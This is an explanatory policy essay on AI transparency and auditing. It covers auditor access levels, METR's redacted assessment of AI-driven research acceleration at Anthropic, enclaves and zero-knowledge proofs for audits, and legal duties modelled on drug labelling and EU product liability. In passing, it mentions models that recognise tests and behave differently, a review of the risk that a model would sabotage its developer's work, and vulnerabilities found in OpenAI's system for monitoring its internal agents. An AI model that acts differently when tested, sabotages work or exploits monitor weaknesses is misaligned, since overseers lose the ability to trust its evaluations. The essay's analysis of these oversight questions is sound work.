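Some developers now state these limits. In a change log dated six days after the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was published, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the failures that remained, the signs that the model recognised tests, and the limits of its monitoring. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and refers readers to a risk report, published in redacted form.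 Both companies warn readers against treating a good test result as complete knowledge, but neither statement identifies a particular fact that nobody knows.

### Why developers publish so little

Google's reasons for leaving things out are competition, security, the lack of standard methods and the difficulty of measuring some things. Companies that refused to take part in the index gave other reasons. One did not consider itself an AI developer, another said it was too busy, and a third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses. The last reason is weak, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

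Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may also withhold information for fear of lawsuits, a motive Google did not mention. A company that lists its training data may help copyright owners sue it, and one that reports risks may help injured customers sue. This fear is a commercial reason for silence, but it does not make the information a trade secret.

IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources used to build its model, so a company can evidently disclose this information and stay in business. This is weaker evidence about frontier developers, because IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and rivals would probably gain more from learning the methods behind a much more expensive model.

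Security does not always require companies to withhold information, either. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft, though those two cite security as a reason to withhold other information. A general description of the safeguards was enough to earn the point.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for Germany's public sector, points out that poor documentation shifts the burden of assessing risk from the developer to the institution that adopts the model. A ministry can test a chatbot to measure its error rate in German, but it can't reliably learn from testing which companies licensed data to the developer.

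## What can outside auditors see, check and publish?

A ministry that buys a chatbot can usually only query it. An auditor may get much more, including the model's weights, the developer's internal documents and interviews with its staff. What the public learns from an audit also depends on how much the developer lets the auditor publish.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the main levels of auditor access. Besides black-box and white-box access, it describes grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the model's internals, and outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developer built and tested the model.

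| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to queries | Error rates, and any harmful behaviour that the prompts bring out |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next token | How close the model came to giving a different answer |
| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Abilities that the model hides or refuses to use, and as much of the mechanism as current methods can read |
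| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results, documents and staff | How the developer built the model, and what it already knows about it |

Queries alone give weak evidence that a model never produces harmful answers. If an auditor sends *n* prompts and gets no harmful answer, the highest rate of harmful answers *p* that fits the result, at 95 per cent confidence, solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. After 300 harmless answers, *p* is about 1 per cent, so a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could still give 10,000 harmful answers a day. Even this limit applies only if the auditor's prompts resemble those of real users. An auditor with the weights can calculate how each change to a prompt would alter the probability of a harmful answer, and use this to search for a prompt that produces one. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether it still has an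 ability it refuses to use.

Outside-the-box access is the best remedy for proprietary opacity because it lets the auditor read the developer's contracts and records. Casper and colleagues also point out that the developer can let an auditor work on the weights through its own servers, without the auditor taking a copy.

Auditors often get a mixture of information from the company and direct access to the model. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, examined the model's ability to do AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also had ten business days to test the model and read its written reasoning. The tests included open-ended research and a contest to train a small language model quickly.

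An auditor that relies on the developer's evidence can still find mistakes in it. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also criticised the survey's size and wording. Anthropic had concluded that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

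Most of this access is voluntary. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and the European Commission can order an evaluation, but a developer can usually refuse access to anyone else. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

### The right to see and the right to publish

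Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the Mythos 5.1 tests before METR signed off on the final text. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of another report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work, and described the redactions in its public review.

An auditor may be allowed to see a fact but not to publish it. It may also be allowed to tell readers that something is missing and whether its conclusions depend on it. This does the developer little harm and lets readers judge how far they are relying on the auditor's word. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions.

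A statement about redactions doesn't cover evidence the developer never put in the document. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

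### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

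METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it received: figures on each main stage of training, the computing power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Almost all of this was outside-the-box access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

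Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning those with a result somebody can grade, about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR is unsure how far the gains carry over to other work, so its finding is narrower than AP's (2026) summary, which said Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

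The published part of the evidence is a trend in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR divided the yearly rise in the score since October 2025 by the yearly rise before then and got 1.9. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

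Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise at the old rate. The unreleased models' scores make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found this by testing its products, and the company let METR publish it.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power for experiments. In this model, progress doubles if labour becomes 3.5 times as productive while computing power stays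 the same, or if both double. A company whose researchers work faster has good reason to buy them more computing power, so some of AI's apparent effect may come from the extra computing power.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens by stating that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

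METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the main items that it saw but could not describe:

- key intermediate measures
- estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that come from better methods rather than more computing power
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

The last item matters most for policy, because information about bottlenecks and forecasts helps readers judge whether the acceleration will continue. METR could not always describe a redaction clearly without revealing the secret. It acknowledges in its report that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

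The deeper access produced evidence that was harder to publish than the evidence from the four-company pilot. This may be a general problem. A company's internal measures of research progress show what speeds up the work, which makes them useful to an auditor and would also make them useful to a competitor.

Anthropic also limited what METR could check. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. The company presumably has records of this split. Readers know about the check only because METR reported that Anthropic had dropped it.

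METR also disclosed two possible threats to its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. It criticised these redactions anyway, but an auditor that needs the developer's permission for its next audit has a reason to soften its criticism.

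METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain, so publishing everything would not have settled the matter. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research as a whole may speed up by less than that, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

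Anthropic therefore cannot fully disclose AI's share of the acceleration, because part of it is unmeasured. The company could randomly assign some projects to go without AI for a month and compare their progress with that of the rest, but this would be expensive and would miss effects that take longer to appear.

### Two versions of one risk report

METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private one. The report was published on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an unreleased internal model.

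Anthropic was more confident in the public version than in the private one about how much AI had sped up its research. Brinsa quotes both. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

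The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. Readers can see when a developer has blacked out a passage, but they have no reason to suspect an omission when it publishes a firmer sentence than its evidence supports.

The number 2 mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the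 early warning threshold.

The August statement and the threshold measure slightly different things. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the August report compared the speed of research with what it would be without AI, while the threshold compares progress with an earlier period. METR's October estimates show how far the two can differ. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would be multiplying it by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. A company whose progress had doubled could therefore truthfully report that AI had not doubled its speed.

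Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted text. On 6 November, she concluded from the public report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Earlier that week, the company had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's report may or may not have prompted the change, but despite the redactions, outsiders could compare the company's statement with an independent estimate.

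### Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the complete METR report. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had until 4 December to provide it or explain each redaction.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. She gave this reason for the redactions as a whole. She accepted that they made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. She broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

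Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He wrote that the committee needed evidence to judge the risks to the country, and that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

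Byrne's distinction is strong. A rival cannot copy a method from a document it never sees, and Anthropic had already shown the evidence to an outside organisation, METR. But METR had agreed to let Anthropic redact what METR published, and a parliamentary committee might not accept such terms. In 2018, another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. Anthropic could reasonably want a firm promise about storage and publication before sending the committee anything.

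White's letter also combines a commercial reason with what may be a safety reason. Anthropic's chief executive has called for developers to slow down, and if rapid progress is dangerous, information that speeds up every laboratory could be dangerous too. Neither reason rules out letting a few people read the document in confidence, but the two would justify different precautions. Commercial secrecy mainly requires keeping the document away from competitors, while a real safety risk would also require protecting it from hostile governments and thieves.

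Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they can do little to enforce a demand against a company based abroad. Anthropic is based in the United States, where Congress has stronger powers. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full report.

### Auditors inside the company

METR's assessment grew into a longer arrangement. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. That comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot send its examiners away. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions.

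OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in November and announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. With four assessors, the public depends less on one organisation's judgement, especially if two of them examine the same question.

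The power to ask for a delay could matter as much as the power to redact. If an assessor finds a flaw in the software that guards a model's weights, a delay gives OpenAI time to fix it. But a delay of several months could make a report on a model's abilities useless, since a newer model may have replaced it. A fixed limit on delays would allow time for repairs without letting the company hold a report back until it is out of date. The agreed scope matters too, as Anthropic's cancelled check of its computing power illustrates.

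An assessor may also need to return to check that vulnerabilities have been fixed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the working system, but METR has not verified this.

### Secure computing environments

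These arrangements all require the developer to trust the auditor with its secrets, but sometimes the auditor has secrets as well. A government tester may not want to show a developer its test questions about nuclear weapons, and the developer may not want to give the government its model weights.

One answer is to run the test in a secure enclave, a part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted from everyone else, including the machine's owner. The audit has four stages:

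1. Both sides agree on a test program, which loads the model and the questions and releases only a score.
2. The chip loads the program and signs a short fingerprint of it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Both sides check the fingerprint, so they know that the chip is running the agreed program.
3. The developer sends its weights and the tester sends its questions, each encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
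4. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

Neither side sees the other's secret, but both have to trust the chip. In 2025, academic researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the developer would have if the test ran in its own data centre. Running the test at a neutral site would reduce the risk.

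An enclave can return the share of dangerous questions that a model answered correctly. But if the program releases only a score, the auditor cannot read an odd answer and follow it up, which is often how investigators find something new.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. In an audit, the developer can use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the weights secret. The auditor checks the proof mathematically instead of relying on a chip.

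The developer first **commits** to its weights, *W*. It combines them with a random number, *r*, to compute a short string, *c* = Com(*W*, *r*), and gives *c* to the auditor. The auditor learns nothing about the weights from *c*. The developer cannot feasibly find different weights that match *c*, so it cannot swap in a safer model after seeing the questions.

The auditor then sends a question, *x*, and the developer **runs the test** to get the answer *y* = *f*(*W*, *x*). The developer computes a **proof**, π, that it knows some *W* and *r* that satisfy both the commitment equation and the answer equation. The auditor **verifies** π using only *c*, *x* and *y*. If the developer used another model or altered the answer, the check fails except with negligible probability.

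Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an auditor can check the result without repeating the multiplication. Suppose the developer claims that tables *P* and *Q* multiply to give *R*. The auditor picks a random list of numbers, *v*, and checks whether *P*(*Qv*) = *Rv*. If *R* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, multiplying them in full takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, and the check takes about 50 million. A zero-knowledge proof uses related random checks, but on numbers that the developer has committed to and keeps hidden.

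Proving that a model produced an answer takes the developer far more computation than producing the answer. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes a system that proves one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, proofs for a thousand test questions could take up to about ten days on the same equipment. Newer methods and more machines can shorten this, but frontier models are much larger, so an auditor would probably ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers.

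The proof also doesn't show whether customers use the model that the developer committed to. To check this, the auditor can collect answers from the public product and ask for proofs of those as well. A chatbot normally picks each token partly at random, so the developer would also have to commit to its random numbers in advance.

### What verification leaves unknown

Zero-knowledge proofs would have helped only a little with the METR report. Anthropic could commit to a table of benchmark scores and prove that the trend in them had steepened by a factor of 1.9, but the proof would not show that Anthropic had reported the scores honestly. Anthropic also could not prove that METR had read a forecast sensibly or drawn the right conclusion from fifteen interviews, because these are matters of judgement. Byrne's committee would still need to read the evidence or trust somebody who had.

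Enclaves and proofs also cannot reveal facts that nobody knows. A proof shows that the committed weights produced an answer, but even the developer, who can see those weights, cannot explain why they produced it. If the model answered safely because it recognised that it was being tested, the proof would still be valid, and the auditor would know no more about how the model behaves with real users.

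## What can the law require when nobody knows the answer?

A court can order a developer to explain why its chatbot recommended a fatal dose of a medicine. If no method can establish the reason, the developer can only admit ignorance or invent an explanation. Lawmakers could instead require the developer to disclose what remains unknown, require it to test how the model behaves, bar such models from certain decisions, or make the developer pay for the harm they cause. But they should first check whether existing methods could find the answer, because it would then be simpler to require the developer to use them.

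### When a duty to measure is enough

When nobody knows a chatbot's error rate for speakers of a particular dialect, the developer can measure it. If the true rate is near 10 per cent, a test of about 900 questions will usually give a figure within 2 percentage points of it. The law can therefore require the developer to run the test and publish the result.

US drug law took this step for children. Under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation on prescription drug labels, 21 CFR 201.57 (FDA, 2017), if a company has not shown that a drug is safe and effective in children of any age, the label must state: "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." A doctor who reads this knows to be careful, but not what dose to give a six-year-old. In 2003, Congress passed the Pediatric Research Equity Act, which requires companies to study many new drugs in children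 unless the FDA waives or postpones the study.

New York City has imposed a similar duty on employers that screen candidates with automated tools. Every year, an independent auditor must compare how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must post a summary. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer with no audit is breaking the law. A law that requires measurement therefore needs to let outsiders check which employers it covers.

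### A duty to state what is unknown

The drug regulation also covers facts that a company may be unable to find out. Subsection 12.1 of a label summarises how the drug works in the body. If nobody knows, the subsection "must contain a statement about the lack of information", and the FDA (2024) edition keeps this wording. FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) warns companies not to suggest untested mechanisms instead, because speculation may mislead doctors.

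The FDA can approve a drug whose mechanism of action is unknown if the drug is safe and has some effect, according to *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*. The paper gives the example of metformin, a diabetes medicine whose workings are still unclear. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2013 to 2023, or about 8 per cent. For approvals from 1980 to 2012, Araujo, Kwon and Seoane-Vazquez (2013), in *What do we know about the mechanism of action of drugs*, found a known mechanism for 67.6 per cent of new drugs other than biologics, and for 19.8 per cent of those that act on the nervous system. The figures differ partly because Araujo and her colleagues counted hypothesised mechanisms separately from known ones.

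An AI law could copy the fixed heading from drug labelling. A drug company has to fill in subsection 12.1, on the drug's mechanism of action, but the statutes on frontier models have no place for a comparable answer. The law could also copy the ban on speculation, which would stop a developer from presenting a model's own account of its reasoning as the real mechanism. The drug regulation also shows how to qualify the phrase "we found no evidence". If studies did not detect a drug in breast milk, the label must give the limits of the test used. A model card could likewise state how rare a behaviour would have to be before the developer's tests would probably miss it.

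The comparison with drugs fails in other ways. A patient can take metformin without knowing how it works because trials have shown that it lowers blood sugar, and the FDA has reviewed them. No US agency has to approve a chatbot before its release. *Brokerage in the Black Box* offers drug regulation as a model for governing AI whose causal workings are unclear, but a label stating that the mechanism is unknown is only a small part of the system it describes, which includes clinical trials, phased approval, monitoring after release and compensation.

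A drug also has a limited number of approved uses and keeps the same active ingredient, while people use a chatbot for almost anything and its developer may change it every month. Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do. If the law only required developers to state that they cannot fully explain their models, every frontier developer would give the same statement. The law would have to require more specific disclosures, such as which serious failures in testing the developer could not explain and which tests were inconclusive.

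Even in medicine, regulators do not tell doctors about all their doubts. *Many Uncertainties With New Cancer Drugs Don't Make it to FDA Label* (Caffrey, 2025) describes a study of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2019 to 2022. The researchers found 213 uncertainties about the clinical trials in the agency's reviews, but the labels included only 56 of them. Of the 107 uncertainties that mattered most to the approval decisions, the labels included 51. The omissions were failures of disclosure, because the FDA already knew about these uncertainties.

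### A duty to test behaviour

The law can require a developer to count a model's failures even if nobody understands the model. Suppose the developer must run *n* = 10,000 independent trials on requests like those of real users, and the model never fails. Like an auditor's run of harmless answers, this result only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 3/*n*, or 3 in 10,000.

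If people then use the model a billion times, the test result is compatible with up to about 300,000 failures. The real number could be far lower, or even zero, but 10,000 trials are too few to show that.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

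The law should therefore require more trials when errors would do more harm, because 300,000 fatal doses would be a catastrophe, while 300,000 wrong film dates from a chatbot would do little damage.

It is also easy to set the bound too low. If the developer produces its 10,000 requests by rewording 100 basic ones, and the model tends to pass or fail all versions of a request together, the developer has in effect run only about 100 independent trials. The upper bound then rises to 3 per cent, or up to 30 million failures in a billion uses.

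The test requests must also resemble real use. Suppose 2 per cent of real conversations run for hours, but the developer tests only short ones. Finding no failures in the short ones is no evidence about the long ones, and the model could fail in all of those. The upper bound on the failure rate across all conversations is then about 0.98 × 0.0003 + 0.02, or just over 2 per cent, which allows about 20 million failures in a billion conversations. More tests on short conversations would hardly change this figure.

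Drug trials have the same weakness. According to Fortune (2017), most of the trials behind FDA approvals involve fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less. A side effect that appears in none of 1,000 patients could still affect 3 in every 1,000. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32 per cent of 222 new treatments approved from 2001 to 2010 had a safety event after they went on sale. Half of these events came more than about four years after approval.

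A duty to test should continue after release. If a model fails once in a million uses, 10,000 trials have only a 1 per cent chance of catching the failure, but a billion uses will produce about 1,000 failures. These failures are hard to notice because, for example, a user who falls ill may never connect the illness with a chatbot's advice. The law could require developers to investigate complaints and to check a random sample of real conversations, with safeguards for privacy.

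### Keeping opaque models out of some decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that many high-stakes decisions do not need an opaque model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, it could be used in the model's place.

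One of her examples predicts another arrest within two years for male defendants aged 18 to 20, for defendants aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for any defendant with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial tool. A defendant can check whether the court counted his offences correctly, and his lawyer can object to the use of his sex.

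Rudin suggests that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Under a milder rule, an organisation that introduced a black box would have to measure and report how accurately interpretable methods do the same job. Regulators could then see how much accuracy would be lost under the stricter rule.

For decisions based on a modest number of recorded facts, using a simple model often sacrifices little or no accuracy. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) predicted reoffending correctly in about 67 per cent of cases using only age and number of previous convictions. COMPAS, which can draw on 137 facts about a person, was correct in about 65 per cent.

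*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a readable model of the risk of death from pneumonia that did at least as well as less readable methods. Because the model was readable, the researchers could see that it had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk, a pattern that can go unnoticed in a black box. Patients with asthma had survived more often because hospitals gave them intensive care, so a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them.

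Deep networks, however, usually have a clear advantage on images, sound and text. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors already rely on treatments nobody can explain, and that proven accuracy should matter more than an explanation. This is a good reason to allow a more accurate black box to read scans, but Rudin's proposal would not forbid one, because it applies only when the black box has no advantage.

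People may also make poor use of a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of flats with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

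The proposal helps least with general language models, because no interpretable model can hold a conversation, translate a contract and write software. A law could still restrict the decisions that people make with them. A bank might use a language model to summarise applicants' letters but a readable formula to decide who gets a loan. An employee would have to check the facts in the summary, since a mistake there would affect the score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau similarly told lenders, in guidance it has since withdrawn, not to use algorithms whose decisions they could not explain.

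A law could also let an opaque model make recommendations but require a person to decide whether to act on them. Wood and Rebera give the example of a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. Someone watching the footage can see the mistake, whereas an autonomous weapon might fire. They argue that people with good judgement and enough knowledge of a system can use it responsibly without fully understanding it. That is plausible when the person can check the output independently, as here. A loan officer cannot check a prediction that an applicant will default in three years, so her approval adds much less protection.

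### Who pays for what nobody knows

Under negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer was careless. If the developer tested its model thoroughly and could not have foreseen the failure, the victim bears the loss. Strict liability shifts the loss to the developer, because the victim does not have to prove fault. In the preamble to the EU's new law on defective products, the European Parliament (2024) calls liability without fault the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly.

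A victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which may be impossible if nobody can explain what the model did. The burden of proof then decides who bears the loss. Suppose 100 people fall ill after following a chatbot's advice, and each loses €10,000. The advice caused 60 of the illnesses, but nobody can tell which. If the courts demand firm proof from each victim, all 100 lose their cases, and the victims bear €600,000 of losses that the chatbot caused. If the courts presume that the advice caused each illness and the developer cannot show otherwise, the developer pays €1 million, including €400,000 for illnesses the advice did not cause.

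The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive provides help that suits different kinds of opacity:

- **The developer knows the fact and withholds it.** If the claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" and can protect any trade secrets in it. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
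- **Nobody has measured the fact.** The developer has no result to disclose, and the directive does not make it run a test. But if another law required the test as a safety measure against this kind of harm, the claimant can prove the breach, and the court again presumes a defect.
- **Nobody can explain what happened.** The court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant still faces excessive difficulty after disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, and shows that what she cannot prove is likely.

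The developer can rebut all of these presumptions. In a case about a fatal dose, it might show that the user typed in the wrong body weight. But if it cannot explain the model's reasoning, it cannot use that reasoning to rebut them, so its ignorance now counts against it.

Mondaq explains that someone injured by an AI system should not have to describe precisely how it works to show excessive difficulty. Freshfields, a law firm, objects that courts may be too quick to declare a case too complex and skip the evidence. That is a real danger with a simple scoring tool, because an expert could use its formula to work out what went wrong, but with a frontier model, more evidence about the mechanism may not settle anything. Courts also have experience adjusting the burden of proof. BIICL, a British legal research institute, studied industrial pollution claims and found that such adjustments were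 familiar in every jurisdiction it examined, and that scientific uncertainty was one of the reasons for them.

Under the directive, a developer escapes liability, and the victim bears the loss, if the developer proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when it released the product or while it still controlled it. The defence depends on whether anyone could have found the defect, not on whether anyone could explain it. If a few thousand test questions would have shown that a chatbot recommends fatal doses, the defence should fail, even if nobody knows why the chatbot does this. A failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations is harder to judge, because a court would have to decide whether a defect counts as discoverable when finding it would take more tests than anyone would run.

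Member states can keep existing laws that exclude this defence. They can also pass new laws excluding it for specific categories of product, if that serves the public interest and is proportionate. A country could, for example, make the developers of medical chatbots pay even for defects nobody could have discovered.

Liability also has limits that no presumption removes. A victim has to realise that a product harmed her, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer is worth. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not a refused loan or a lost job. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make other claims about AI easier to prove, including claims of discrimination in recruitment, but withdrew it in 2025. A rejected applicant still has to rely on discrimination law, data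 protection law and national rules on fault.

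## Which policy errors come from confusing the kinds?

Warnings, testing duties and presumptions of liability are useful when nobody knows why a system did something. If somebody does know, it is simpler to require them to disclose it. Courts, companies and researchers have sometimes chosen the wrong remedy because they misjudged why information was unavailable, though most had a respectable argument for their choice.

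### A secret formula treated as a difficult one

Prosecutors in Wisconsin believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing judge had a report with his COMPAS scores for the risk of reoffending. Loomis scored high risk on all three scales, and the judge mentioned this when ruling out probation. The sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

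Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a score when the developer, Northpointe, treated its calculation as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected the argument. Instead of disclosure, it ordered written warnings. Any report that contains COMPAS scores must now tell the judge that:

- the developer has used trade secrecy to avoid revealing how it weighs the factors
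- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest that the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody has checked the tool against Wisconsin's own population
- its developer did not design it for sentencing.

Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence.

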